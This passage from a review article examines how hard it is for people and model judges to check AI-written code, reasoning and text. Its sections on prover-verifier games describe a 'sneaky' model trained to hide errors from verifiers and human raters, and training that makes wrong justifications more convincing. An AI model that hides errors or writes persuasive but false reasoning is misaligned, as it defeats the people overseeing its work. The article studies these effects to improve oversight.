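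The main comparison used GPT-3.5 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. On 600 tasks chosen because earlier models had done badly on them, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote functions that averaged 99% of the length of the human versions in Python and 95% in Java. Model-written code therefore does not always look shorter and simpler. A single score can also hide differences that a reviewer would care about. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), human-written and model-written code for 2,735 tasks had about the same overall readability score but different readability problems.

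The metrics become less trustworthy once someone optimises for them. An empty function, for example, has the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity but obviously doesn't do its job. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code and retests some of the techniques. Having a model revise its code in response to an analyser's warnings removed more warnings than choosing the best of several attempts did. But a model acting as judge rated the revised code lower for all four models tested. The paper also describes training that rewarded an automated quality score and ended with models writing trivial code.

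### Denser programs after training

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters missed more faults after the model's training, and the structure of the wrong programs also changed. They had fewer helper functions (small functions that each handle one part of a task) and higher cyclomatic complexity. The researchers believe this made the logic too hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests instead. In one example, the initial model put the main logic in a separate function called `check`, where raters could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program for the same problem used nested loops and conditions with no helper functions.

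The two changes may be the same change measured twice. Suppose a program has six decisions spread evenly over three functions, so each function scores 3. If the programmer merges them into one function, it scores 7, although the program makes the same decisions. The average per function more than doubles, while the total for the whole program, *E* − *N* + 2*P*, falls from 9 to 7 because there are fewer functions.

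The density may also be a side effect of the training set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that programs could be at most 384 tokens long. A helper function uses tokens on its first line, its return statement and every call to it. A program that ran past the limit would be cut off and probably fail its tests, so training would favour compact code even if no human read it. The shortened problem descriptions may also have affected how the model wrote. Repeating the training with a generous limit and complete descriptions would help to separate these explanations. If the programs became just as dense, the limit could not be the main cause.

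The comparison doesn't show that density made raters miss the faults, because the trained model's programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A cleaner experiment would use two versions of one incorrect program, one with helper functions and one without, that give the same output for every input. Different raters would check each version. Any given test would have the same result on both, so a difference in detection rates would have to come from how people read the code or which tests they thought of.

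### Checking code without reading it

Tests can make dense code easy to check. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so a rater can cover every case by comparing the leap-year function with a trusted calendar library for 400 consecutive years. The comparison finds the fault in a fraction of a second, and it would work equally well if the function had fifty nested conditions.

The choice of tests matters more here than the complexity of the code. The function is wrong for only one year in 400, so testing three random years has about a 0.7% chance, 1 − (399/400)³, of revealing the fault. A rater who knows that century years are special will try 2000 and find the fault.

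Types help in a similar way. A type is a label for the kind of value that a piece of code accepts or returns, such as a whole number or a true-or-false value. A type checker can confirm that a function returns a true-or-false value for every whole number, without anyone running or reading the function. It rules out one class of error completely but misses others, such as the one in the faulty leap-year function.

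Both methods depend on how easily someone can state what a correct result looks like. A sorting function must return the same items in ascending order, and a short test can check this however complex the code is. For other code, the correct result is hard to establish. A one-line function that calculates a person's tax by multiplying their income by 0.19 has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0, but a rater has to look up the tax law to check it.

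## Reasoning steps and how deeply they depend on one another

A rater can test a sorting function without reading it, but nobody can run a written argument, so the rater has to follow its steps. This can be hard because there are many steps (step count), because each one leaves a lot for the reader to work out (step size), or because the steps rest on long chains of earlier ones (step depth). Suppose a model explains why each date falls on the same day of the week as it did 400 years earlier:

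| Step | Claim | Relies on | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In any 400 consecutive years, 100 are divisible by 4. | – | 0 |
| 2 | Four are divisible by 100. | – | 0 |
| 3 | One is divisible by 400. | – | 0 |
| 4 | So 100 − 4 + 1 = 97 are leap years. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Without leap days, 400 years have 146,000 days. | – | 0 |
| 6 | With leap days, they have 146,097. | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 7 | That is exactly 20,871 weeks. | 6 | 3 |
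| 8 | So the weekdays repeat every 400 years. | 7 | 4 |

To turn this into a dependency graph, draw a dot for each step and an arrow to it from every earlier step that it relies on. Arrows run from steps 1, 2 and 3 to step 4, from steps 4 and 5 to step 6, and then from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8. The depth of a step is the number of arrows on the longest path leading to it:

> depth = 0 if the step relies on no earlier step
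>
> depth = 1 + the greatest depth among the steps it relies on, otherwise

The solution has eight steps and a depth of 4. If every step relied on the one before it, the depth would be 7.

Step size has no agreed unit, but some steps clearly require more work from the reader than others. Step 4 needs one line of arithmetic. Step 8 also depends on leap years falling in the same places in every 400-year period, which is true but never mentioned in the solution. The model could have written only that 400 years contain 97 leap years and that the weekdays therefore repeat. That version has two steps and a depth of 1, but the reader has to work out the number of days and divide by seven. Leaving out steps lowers the step count and often the depth, but can make a solution harder to check.

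### Local and inherited errors

To check a step locally, a rater takes the earlier steps as given and judges only whether this one follows from them. Suppose the model fails to apply step 3 and writes in step 4 that there are 100 − 4 = 96 leap years. It then gets 146,096 days in step 6 and a remainder of six after dividing by seven in step 7, so it concludes in step 8 that the weekdays don't repeat. Steps 6, 7 and 8 are all false because of the error in step 4, but each follows from the steps before it, so step 4 contains the only local error.

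A rater who judges each step locally will mark one of the eight steps as wrong, while a rater who asks whether each step is true will mark four. A study that reports an error rate per step therefore has to state which question its raters answered. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) requires each step to be relevant, mathematically accurate and logically coherent, and describes these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Step 6 is false but meets all three, since 146,000 + 96 is 146,096.

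Depth doesn't add to the work of local checking, because a rater can check the steps in any order. Eight steps need eight checks whether they form one chain or several short ones. To confirm that step 6 is true, the rater has to check it and the five steps it relies on directly or indirectly. The number of steps to check is a better guide to the work than the depth of step 6, which is only 2. Depth matters more to someone who starts from a suspicious result. A reader who knows that the weekdays do repeat can see that step 8 is false, but has to go back through steps 7 and 6 to find the mistake in step 4.

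### How checking errors accumulate

If a rater judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and a solution has twelve steps, the probability that all twelve verdicts are right is:

> 0.95¹² = 0.54

To get all twelve right 90% of the time, the rater would need an accuracy of about 99.1% per step.

The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. This is often false. A rater who misunderstands a concept may misjudge every step that uses it, and one who spends too long on the early steps will have to rush the later ones. If 5% of raters get every step wrong and the rest get every step right, all twelve verdicts are right 95% of the time. If no rater makes more than one mistake, all twelve are right 40% of the time (1 − 12 × 0.05). With 95% accuracy per step, the chance that all twelve verdicts are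 right can be anywhere from 40% to 95%.

Missed errors and false alarms on single steps affect the verdict on the whole solution differently. Suppose a rater misses 5% of wrong steps, objects to 5% of correct ones, and rejects a solution after objecting to any step. If the verdicts on different steps are independent, the rater will reject 46% of correct twelve-step solutions. If a twelve-step solution has one wrong step, the rater will reject it 1 − 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ = 97% of the time, but will object to that step alone only 54% of the time. The rater rejects longer solutions with one wrong step more often only because they have more correct steps that can trigger false alarms. A rater who never raised a false alarm would reject 95% of solutions with one wrong step, regardless of length.

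### Steps that the writer leaves out

Missing steps seem to be harder to notice than false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 crowdworkers a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the rest. Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. *d′*, which measures how well raters tell faulty reasoning from sound, is calculated here from the published rates.

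| Planted error | People who reported an error | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

A missing step makes the next one larger, because the reader has to supply what the writer left out. The reader also has no sentence to object to. However, the question may have lowered the rate for missing steps, since someone who noticed the gap could reasonably answer that nothing in the text was factually or logically wrong. People answered only yes or no, so some who reported an error may have had a different one in mind.

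Moral judgments leave more room for disagreement than mathematics, so the percentages may not apply to other reasoning. But the gap is large, and Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common fault in the ordinary reasoning of six models. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement with the model's verdict or their stated trust in it.

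### Labelling errors step by step

Researchers need step-level gold labels to calculate a detection rate for reasoning steps. These labels take a lot of work to produce because someone has to read and judge the whole argument instead of just checking the answer against a key. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset for testing whether a verifier can tell if a chain of reasoning correctly justifies its answer. The dataset includes right answers with wrong reasoning, like some of Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions.

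The labels also depend on what counts as an error. Models often correct themselves partway through their reasoning. For example, a model might write that there are 96 leap years, then add that it forgot the year 2000. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had annotators flag both corrected and uncorrected mistakes, whereas an earlier dataset, DeltaBench, leaves out the corrected ones. If a model makes ten errors and corrects four, a rater who marks only the other six detects 60% of the errors under the first rule and 100% under the second.

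Some studies, including Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, ask annotators to mark only the first error, so annotators don't have to decide whether later steps contain new mistakes or only inherit the first one. This method works well for a single chain, where most later errors come from the first. But in the calendar solution, step 5 doesn't rely on step 4. If the model miscounted the leap years and also multiplied 400 by 365 incorrectly, a label for the first error would record only the miscount, and a rater who found the multiplication error would appear to have found the wrong step.

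*When the Chain Breaks* also describes a tool that highlights suspicious steps for a person to check. Its designers preferred false alarms to missed errors, because a reader can quickly dismiss a false alarm but has to search the entire chain to find an error the tool missed. That is sensible as long as readers also check the steps that aren't highlighted, since otherwise they will accept every error the tool misses.

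### Showing readers how the steps connect

If dependencies make reasoning hard to check, drawing them for the reader should help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, using 125 undergraduates and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, without a time limit. Nine contained a planted error, and one was correct. Students who called a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step.

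One group read plain text. Another saw a graph with dots for quantities and lines for the operations connecting them. A third saw the steps as highlighted text, and the fourth saw them as simplified code.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
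| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups, so the improvement could come from greater suspicion. Detection did rise, since only one item in ten was correct. The detection rate must lie between 71% and 82% in the plain-text group, from (7.35 − 1)/9 to 7.35/9, and between 84% and 95% in the graph group. The false alarm rate could be almost anything. The better scores for finding the faulty step suggest that the students were not simply rejecting more solutions, because suspicion alone doesn't help locate an error.

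The experiment doesn't show that drawing the dependencies helped. All three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity and buttons for moving through the solution, and their results did not differ significantly from one another. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a mistake, so its overall significance tests need rechecking.

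### Solutions that a weak model can check

Training can also change how a model writes its steps. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to answer grade-school problems correctly, without rewarding clear reasoning. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

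The researchers then had people judge solutions from before and after this training. They collected 15,983 judgments, not counting those from four raters who did no better than chance. Raters had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. They made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

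Length could explain some of these errors. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 180 words in 45 seconds, and a second way of solving the problem adds steps that the answer doesn't depend on. The gap might be much smaller if raters had unlimited time. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap. Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but told raters to judge the validity of the whole solution. If a rater followed the instructions and rejected a right answer because the reasoning was nonsense, the researchers recorded an error.

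To keep solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. In each round, they trained the verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, then trained the prover in two roles. The helpful role earned the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier judged correct. The next round's verifier also trained on these solutions, so tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers stopped working.

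After several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those from before training, and the model solved more problems than it had before training. Its accuracy gain was about half the gain from training on answers alone. People also reached correct verdicts faster, although these times exclude wrong verdicts and are censored by the 45-second limit.

One problem states that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model's solution says only that Shawna is 3² = 9 and her father is 9 × 5 = 45. After the game, the solution first states Aliya's age and then explains where each number in the multiplication comes from. The training made the steps smaller, but both solutions make the same two calculations, and the second calculation still depends on the first.

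In the sneaky solutions to this problem, the error moves to a less obvious place. In an early round, the model correctly found that Shawna is 9 but wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. Two rounds later, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15, and then calculated that 5 × 15 = 75. All of the arithmetic is now right, and the father's age is wrong only because it is based on Shawna's incorrect age. To notice the mistake, a reader has to compare the first calculation with the wording of the problem.

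People became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten raters and a one-minute limit. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

The main result is still good evidence that writing for a weak model can help people. But the solutions became hard to read when the verifier model had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, or as much as the prover, though the researchers can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. A weak model is also an uncertain substitute for a person. In Zhu and colleagues' study, written justifications considerably improved models' verdicts but didn't improve students' verdicts.

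### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write readable solutions a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this loss at 20 percentage points in the original experiment. The model trained with the prover-verifier game solved 60% of the problems, while the model trained only on answers solved 80%.

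They argue that the tax comes from asking one model to do two jobs. Kirchner and colleagues define a model's solutions as checkable only if they are always correct, the verifier accepts them, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a similar model could write. Kim and Lee drop the requirement that the model always be correct. The verifier must still accept the model's correct solutions and reject all incorrect ones, so its false alarm and miss rates must both be zero. Under this definition, a model can be wrong on some problems and still write checkable solutions to others.

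Their method trains one model, the solver, to answer correctly. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer. As in the original game, there is also a sneaky version, which writes solutions that support wrong answers.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |
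| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. The single model's 22.3% may overstate the tax. Kim and Lee point out that this model could not reason privately before writing its solution, which could be another main reason for its low score. They also used small, old models (a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for solving and translating).

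They observed that translation made the solutions shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people find them easier to check. Such a test would need to include the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. A translator that keeps a wrong answer has to argue for it, and a tidier argument could make readers more likely to accept it.

### When another model follows the reasoning

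*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) defines verifiability as the share of questions on which a second model, given the first model's reasoning, reaches the same answer. Across 28 pairs of models, this share averaged 96.6% on GSM8K and 80.5% on a set of commonsense questions.

This score is a poor measure of whether a rater can tell right from wrong, because agreeing with a wrong answer raises it. Suppose a sender gets 20% of its answers wrong and a receiver disagrees with it on 3.4% of all questions. Even if every disagreement is about a wrong answer, the receiver has rejected only 17% of the wrong answers (3.4/20). A perfect rater would reject all of them, giving a verifiability score of 80%. The instructions also told senders to end with their final answer, and a receiver that sees this line can copy it without following the steps.

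Aggarwal and colleagues' test of corrupted reasoning is more informative. They told each sender to rewrite its own correct reasoning to include one fatal error and omit the final answer. They then gave the corrupted reasoning to receivers that had answered the question correctly on their own. On GSM8K, the receivers switched to a wrong answer 49.2% of the time on average. A receiver that calculates correctly from a corrupted step inherits the error, just as a later step in the same solution would.

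Larger receivers were not reliably more resistant. Phi4, with 14 billion parameters, switched 27% of the time on GSM8K, while a Llama model five times its size switched 36% of the time. Switching rates varied more by sender, with averages from 15% to 77%, but the sender with the lowest average often refused to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct version. Annotators also unanimously called the corrupted text incoherent in 227 of 1,000 sampled cases. The experiment therefore shows that a bad argument can make a receiver answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right, but it doesn't give a clean detection rate for single wrong steps.

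### Proofs that software checks

Machine checking almost entirely removes the difficulty of verifying a proof whose steps depend deeply on one another. The writer states a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant breaks the proof into very small inferences and checks each one against a fixed set of rules, so the reader doesn't have to follow them. The program makes practically no mistakes in these checks. With 95% accuracy per step, the chance of getting twelve steps right is only 54%, while with 100% accuracy there would be no doubt about even a million steps.

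The reader does have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a model proves this about the faulty leap-year function:

> For every year not divisible by 100, the function returns "true" exactly when the year is divisible by 4.

The theorem is true, and the proof assistant will accept a correct proof of it. But the theorem leaves out century years, so the function can still get 2000 wrong. To notice this, a person has to compare the statement with the actual calendar rule, because checking the proof won't reveal the omission.

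Definitions can hide the same kind of gap. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtraction on the natural numbers can't go below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction could misread a theorem that subtracts natural numbers. Definitions also rely on other definitions, so a reader may have to trace them back through many layers to be sure what a theorem about advanced mathematics states.

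## People and models asked to judge verifiability directly

Experiments in which people check a text need many raters, so researchers often use cheaper substitutes. Some researchers have language models attempt the check and count how often the models reach the right verdict. Others ask people or models to score how checkable a text looks, without checking it.

### Four groups of answers

Zhu and colleagues used model raters to measure whether a written justification helps a reader judge an answer. Their balanced score averages the share of correct verdicts with the justification over four groups, defined by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification:

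> balanced score = (share in group 1 + share in group 2 + share in group 3 + share in group 4) / 4

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

| Answer | Verdict without justification | Answers | Correct verdicts with justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Approved (error missed) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Rejected (error caught) | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Right | Rejected (false alarm) | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
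| Right | Approved | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |

With the justification, the rater judges 85 of the 100 answers correctly, but the balanced score is only 2.70/4 = 0.675 because the large, easy group of right answers counts no more than any other group. A rater who approved every answer would score 0.5, the same as someone tossing a coin.

The balanced score can also differ from the detection rate. This rater catches 13 of the 20 wrong answers, or 65%, but the average of its detection rates for the two groups of wrong answers is 0.50, because the group of four counts as much as the group of sixteen. One different verdict in the group of four would change the balanced score by 0.06.

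### More accurate models and their remaining errors

Zhu and colleagues tracked two models with seven or eight billion parameters through training. The table shows one of them, Tulu, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Instruction tuning trains a model on example answers, and preference training then rewards the kind of answer that judges prefer. The last four columns give the share of correct verdicts whose justification falls in each group.

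| Stage | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong, missed before | Wrong, caught before | Right, rejected before | Right, approved before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference training | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Released model | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

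Preference training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. But after training, raters who saw the justification caught a smaller share of the wrong answers they had missed without it, down from 0.717 to 0.602. Across two models and four sets of questions, this share fell in six of eight cases. Among wrong answers that raters had caught without the justification, the share they still caught with it fell in all eight. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes justifications for wrong answers more convincing.

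Preference training nearly halved the number of wrong answers, so the fall could also have occurred because the remaining ones were already harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues compared all the wrong answers at each stage, whereas Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both times.

They conclude that verifiability does not improve when accuracy does. Their data support this for wrong answers but not for the overall balanced score. That score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the base model to the released one in all eight cases, mostly because raters approved more of the right answers.

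The comparison between different models has a similar weakness. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, DeepSeek-V3 was right 83% of the time and the much smaller OLMo2-7B 56%. Of the wrong answers that raters missed without seeing the justification, they caught 5% of DeepSeek's and 48% of OLMo2's when they saw it. The raters were three inexpensive models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), and a rater is unlikely to catch a mistake it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistakes when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. DeepSeek's errors may therefore be easier for people to catch than these results suggest.

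Very accurate models also leave few errors to judge. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each set, and Qwen3 correctly answered 98% of those from MATH500, a set of competition problems. If it answered each question once, it gave about four wrong answers, and these determined half of its balanced score.

### Do models miss what people miss?

The study with 19 students and 40 MATH500 answers tested whether the three model raters can stand in for people. The students had passed a screening test. They couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, and had four minutes to judge each answer. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight others without one.

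The students gave 287 verdicts, not counting attention checks. Even if all the verdicts were independent, a 95% interval for the change in the students' accuracy with justifications would run from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 6.

With justifications, the models and students agreed with a kappa of 0.501. Some of this agreement arises simply because both are usually correct. Half of the 40 answers were right, so if mistakes are spread evenly between right and wrong answers, every rater approves half of them. Suppose that a model with accuracy *a* and a student with accuracy *b* also make unrelated mistakes. Then:

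> kappa = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

For the justified answers, this gives 0.696 × 0.618 = 0.43. The next table compares this prediction with the measured kappa in each setting. In two of the settings, the models wrote out some reasoning before their verdict.

| Setting for the models | Model accuracy | Student accuracy | Kappa if mistakes are unrelated | Measured kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification, immediate verdict | 0.550 | 0.836 | 0.07 | 0.065 |
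| No justification, reasoning first | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.47 | 0.481 |
| Justification, immediate verdict | 0.848 | 0.809 | 0.43 | 0.501 |
| Justification, reasoning first | 0.908 | 0.809 | 0.50 | 0.488 |

Only one of the four measured values is clearly above the prediction. Even in that setting, a model misjudged only about 24% of the answers that a student misjudged, compared with the 15% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The models were about as accurate as the students, but there is little evidence that the same answers were hard for both.

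For their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the students. The raters reasoned first when they had no justification and gave an immediate verdict when they had one, so the two verdicts differ in both justification and reasoning. The justification raised the accuracy of both immediate and reasoned verdicts, but in the chosen settings accuracy was 0.850 without it and 0.848 with it. The balanced score uses the verdict without a justification only to sort the answers, so the mismatch affects which answers count as hard. Chance also affects the sorting, because each rater gives only one such verdict per answer. In the human study, the researchers sorted the answers by immediate verdicts instead, so they never compared models with people on the groups used in the main experiments.

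They also don't report how well the students agreed with one another, which would show whether 0.501 is low. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a suitable comparison, which tests whether the model matches a group of human annotators at least as well as a member of that group does. The result can depend on what is being judged. When three people rated summaries, GPT-4o met this standard against all three on coherence and against none of them on consistency with the source.

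Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting the justifications as numbered steps, which lowered the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.05 for all three models tested on GSM8K. Structured formats helped the students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but those formats were also interactive. Given these mixed results, developers should test a new format on people before adopting it.

Adding outside information worked better. In one method, a model compared a solution with several alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score on mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08. In another, for factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten text showed a note beside each claim that model had flagged. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09, but a rater could get those answers right by trusting the notes, without verifying anything.

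### Scoring how checkable a text looks

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, scored misleading news articles written by language models on how much work they would make for fact-checkers. They rated five qualities from 1 to 5, including these two:

| Score | Checkability | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only opinion, or rhetoric that nobody could verify | A reader could debunk it in under a minute |
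| 2 | Mostly opinion, with a few checkable elements | A few public sources are enough |
| 3 | Some specific claims, some vague ones | Hours of research or specialist reading |
| 4 | Mostly specific, checkable claims | An expert or restricted data |
| 5 | Many separate claims that evidence could refute | Several claims need an expert, and some may be unverifiable |

Two of the researchers independently scored 100 articles. They saw only the text and couldn't search, so their scores describe how much effort an article looks like it would take to verify. The researchers then tuned a model judge, GPT-5.2, on 50 of these articles and tested it on the other 50.

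The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. By convention, an alpha of 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions and 0.800 is reliable. The tuned judge's agreement with each person was at least 0.667 on all five qualities. It was highest, above 0.800, on how credible an article's sources seem. Two other models, not tuned in the same way, agreed slightly less. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to underrate the effort needed to check scientific and policy articles that require a specialist.

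This agreement shows that people and models can apply the scale consistently. No annotator checked any articles, so the agreement doesn't show that an article rated 4 takes longer to check than one rated 2. The annotators also helped design the study, so outsiders might apply the scale less consistently.

Huang and colleagues compared the scores with the results of an automated fact-checker that searched the web. Groups of articles with higher cost scores had more claims for which the fact-checker found insufficient evidence. This supports the scale, but group averages don't show how well a score predicts the result for a single article.

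The scores did worse when compared with the fact-checker's spending, which is a more direct test. The researchers report average costs for seven groups of articles. The group with the highest cost score took 17.4 US cents per article to check, while the most expensive group, at 23.0 cents, ranked only fourth by score. Across the seven groups, the correlation between score and spending is about 0.1. Seven points are too few for a firm conclusion, and an automated checker that stops early costs little to run even on a hard article. Still, the result suggests that perceived cost is not a reliable measure of time or money.

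The two scales also measure different things. On a range from 0 to 100, two groups of invented articles had checkability scores of 98.5 and 99.2 but cost scores of 52.3 and 79.2. The first cost score corresponds roughly to hours of research and the second to consulting an expert. Almost all of these articles were full of specific claims, but that was a very poor indicator of how hard they would be to check.

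An earlier benchmark, JailNewsBench, uses "verifiability" differently and scores an article by the claim that is hardest to check. An article with ten claims that each take twenty minutes to check would get the same score as an article with one such claim, although checking it takes ten times as long. JailNewsBench's verifiability score correlated only weakly with the checkability and cost scores in *VEX-Bench*.

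### Prompts that label a claim verifiable

Many automated systems ask a model for a yes-or-no label instead of a score. The prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty*, taken from a benchmark called FactBench, covers only a claim's content. The researchers also used the labels in training, rewarding a model for the share of its claims that passed.

The table compares this kind of label with what a reader could do. The claims about gold and the periodic table come from *Think Through Uncertainty*, and the other two are invented for this comparison.

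| Claim | Passes? | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| *Inter gravissimas* removed ten days from October 1582. | Probably | By reading one passage of the bull |
| Fewer than a third of the adults in Kent mentioned the new calendar on 14 September 1752. | Probably | No record is likely to exist |
| If demand for gold jewellery disappeared, the price of gold could drop. | Yes | By economic reasoning, since the condition has never been met |
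| The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table. | No | By looking at the series in the original question |

The claim about Kent meets all the criteria because it names a place, a date and a quantity and is either true or false, but nobody could realistically collect the evidence to check it. Adding detail can therefore make a vague claim pass the prompt's criteria without making it any easier to check. A model rewarded for passing could learn to invent such details unless its training also penalised false claims, as the training in *Think Through Uncertainty* did.

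The claim about the periodic table fails because it doesn't identify the series. But the user had just written "hydrogen, lithium, boron", so anyone reading the whole exchange can see it is false. The label is useful for deciding which claims to send to an automated checker that receives them without context.

Zhu and colleagues' fact-checking prompt separates verifiable from unverifiable claims differently. It lets a checker label a claim "not verifiable", rather than correct or incorrect, if the claim is a matter of opinion or needs more context or outside knowledge. A checker that doesn't know the history of the calendar could therefore label the claim about the bull "not verifiable", while a better-informed one would call it correct.

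People and models also apply such labels differently. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, the model whose mix of error labels was closest to that of the human annotators still used "non-checkable" less often than they did. Its marks overlapped less with the annotators' marks than the annotators' marks did with each other (for longer descriptions, an F1 of about 0.16 compared with 0.34), though many of the annotators were careless.

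### When a model's verdict can stand for a person's

If a model will do the checking, its own detection rate is the right measure. To use that rate as an estimate for people, researchers need to compare the model with people on the same parts of the output. Matching overall rates are not enough, because the model and people may miss different claims. Suppose that people catch 60 of 100 false claims and a model also catches 60, but their misses are unrelated. The model will catch about 24 of the 40 claims that people miss, and a researcher who relies on it will wrongly call those 24 easy for people to verify.

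This kind of mistake matters most when models are better than people at checking. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, for example, the models' detection rate would overstate how safely the code could be left to human reviewers. If models instead miss errors that people would easily notice, the result is mainly wasted effort on parts that readers could have checked themselves.

Models can also be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. People rejected 28% of the answers. The judge rejected 97% of those, but also 15% of the answers that people accepted. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were accurate but lacked detail. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three model judges passed more explanations of program failures than people did, especially when judging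 brevity. That study had only 24 explanations and 12 participants, but the difference between the two papers suggests that a correction for a judge's strictness or leniency on one task may not work on another.

The rater must also have the same information as the reader. In the legal study, the human raters had the official answer and the relevant documents. Ordinary readers have no answer key, and neither does a model meant to represent them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deliberately produces judges with high error rates by removing the reference answer from some of its tests, so that the judge has to solve each problem itself. A model's good agreement with people when both have the key is therefore weak evidence about checking without it.

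Using several model judges protects against mistakes only if they make different ones. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. If two judges each get 20% of verdicts wrong, both will be wrong on 4% of items when their errors are unrelated, but on about 13% when they share two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. *JABER* (2026) estimates both the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the judges share a bias, so further agreement doesn't automatically count as confirmation.

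When the rater shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the text, that model's errors look harder to catch than they are for people. If the same rater also supplies the gold labels, the study records these errors as correct answers, so they disappear from the results. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) concerns a related problem in grammar tests, where a model replaces the people who decide which test items are valid.

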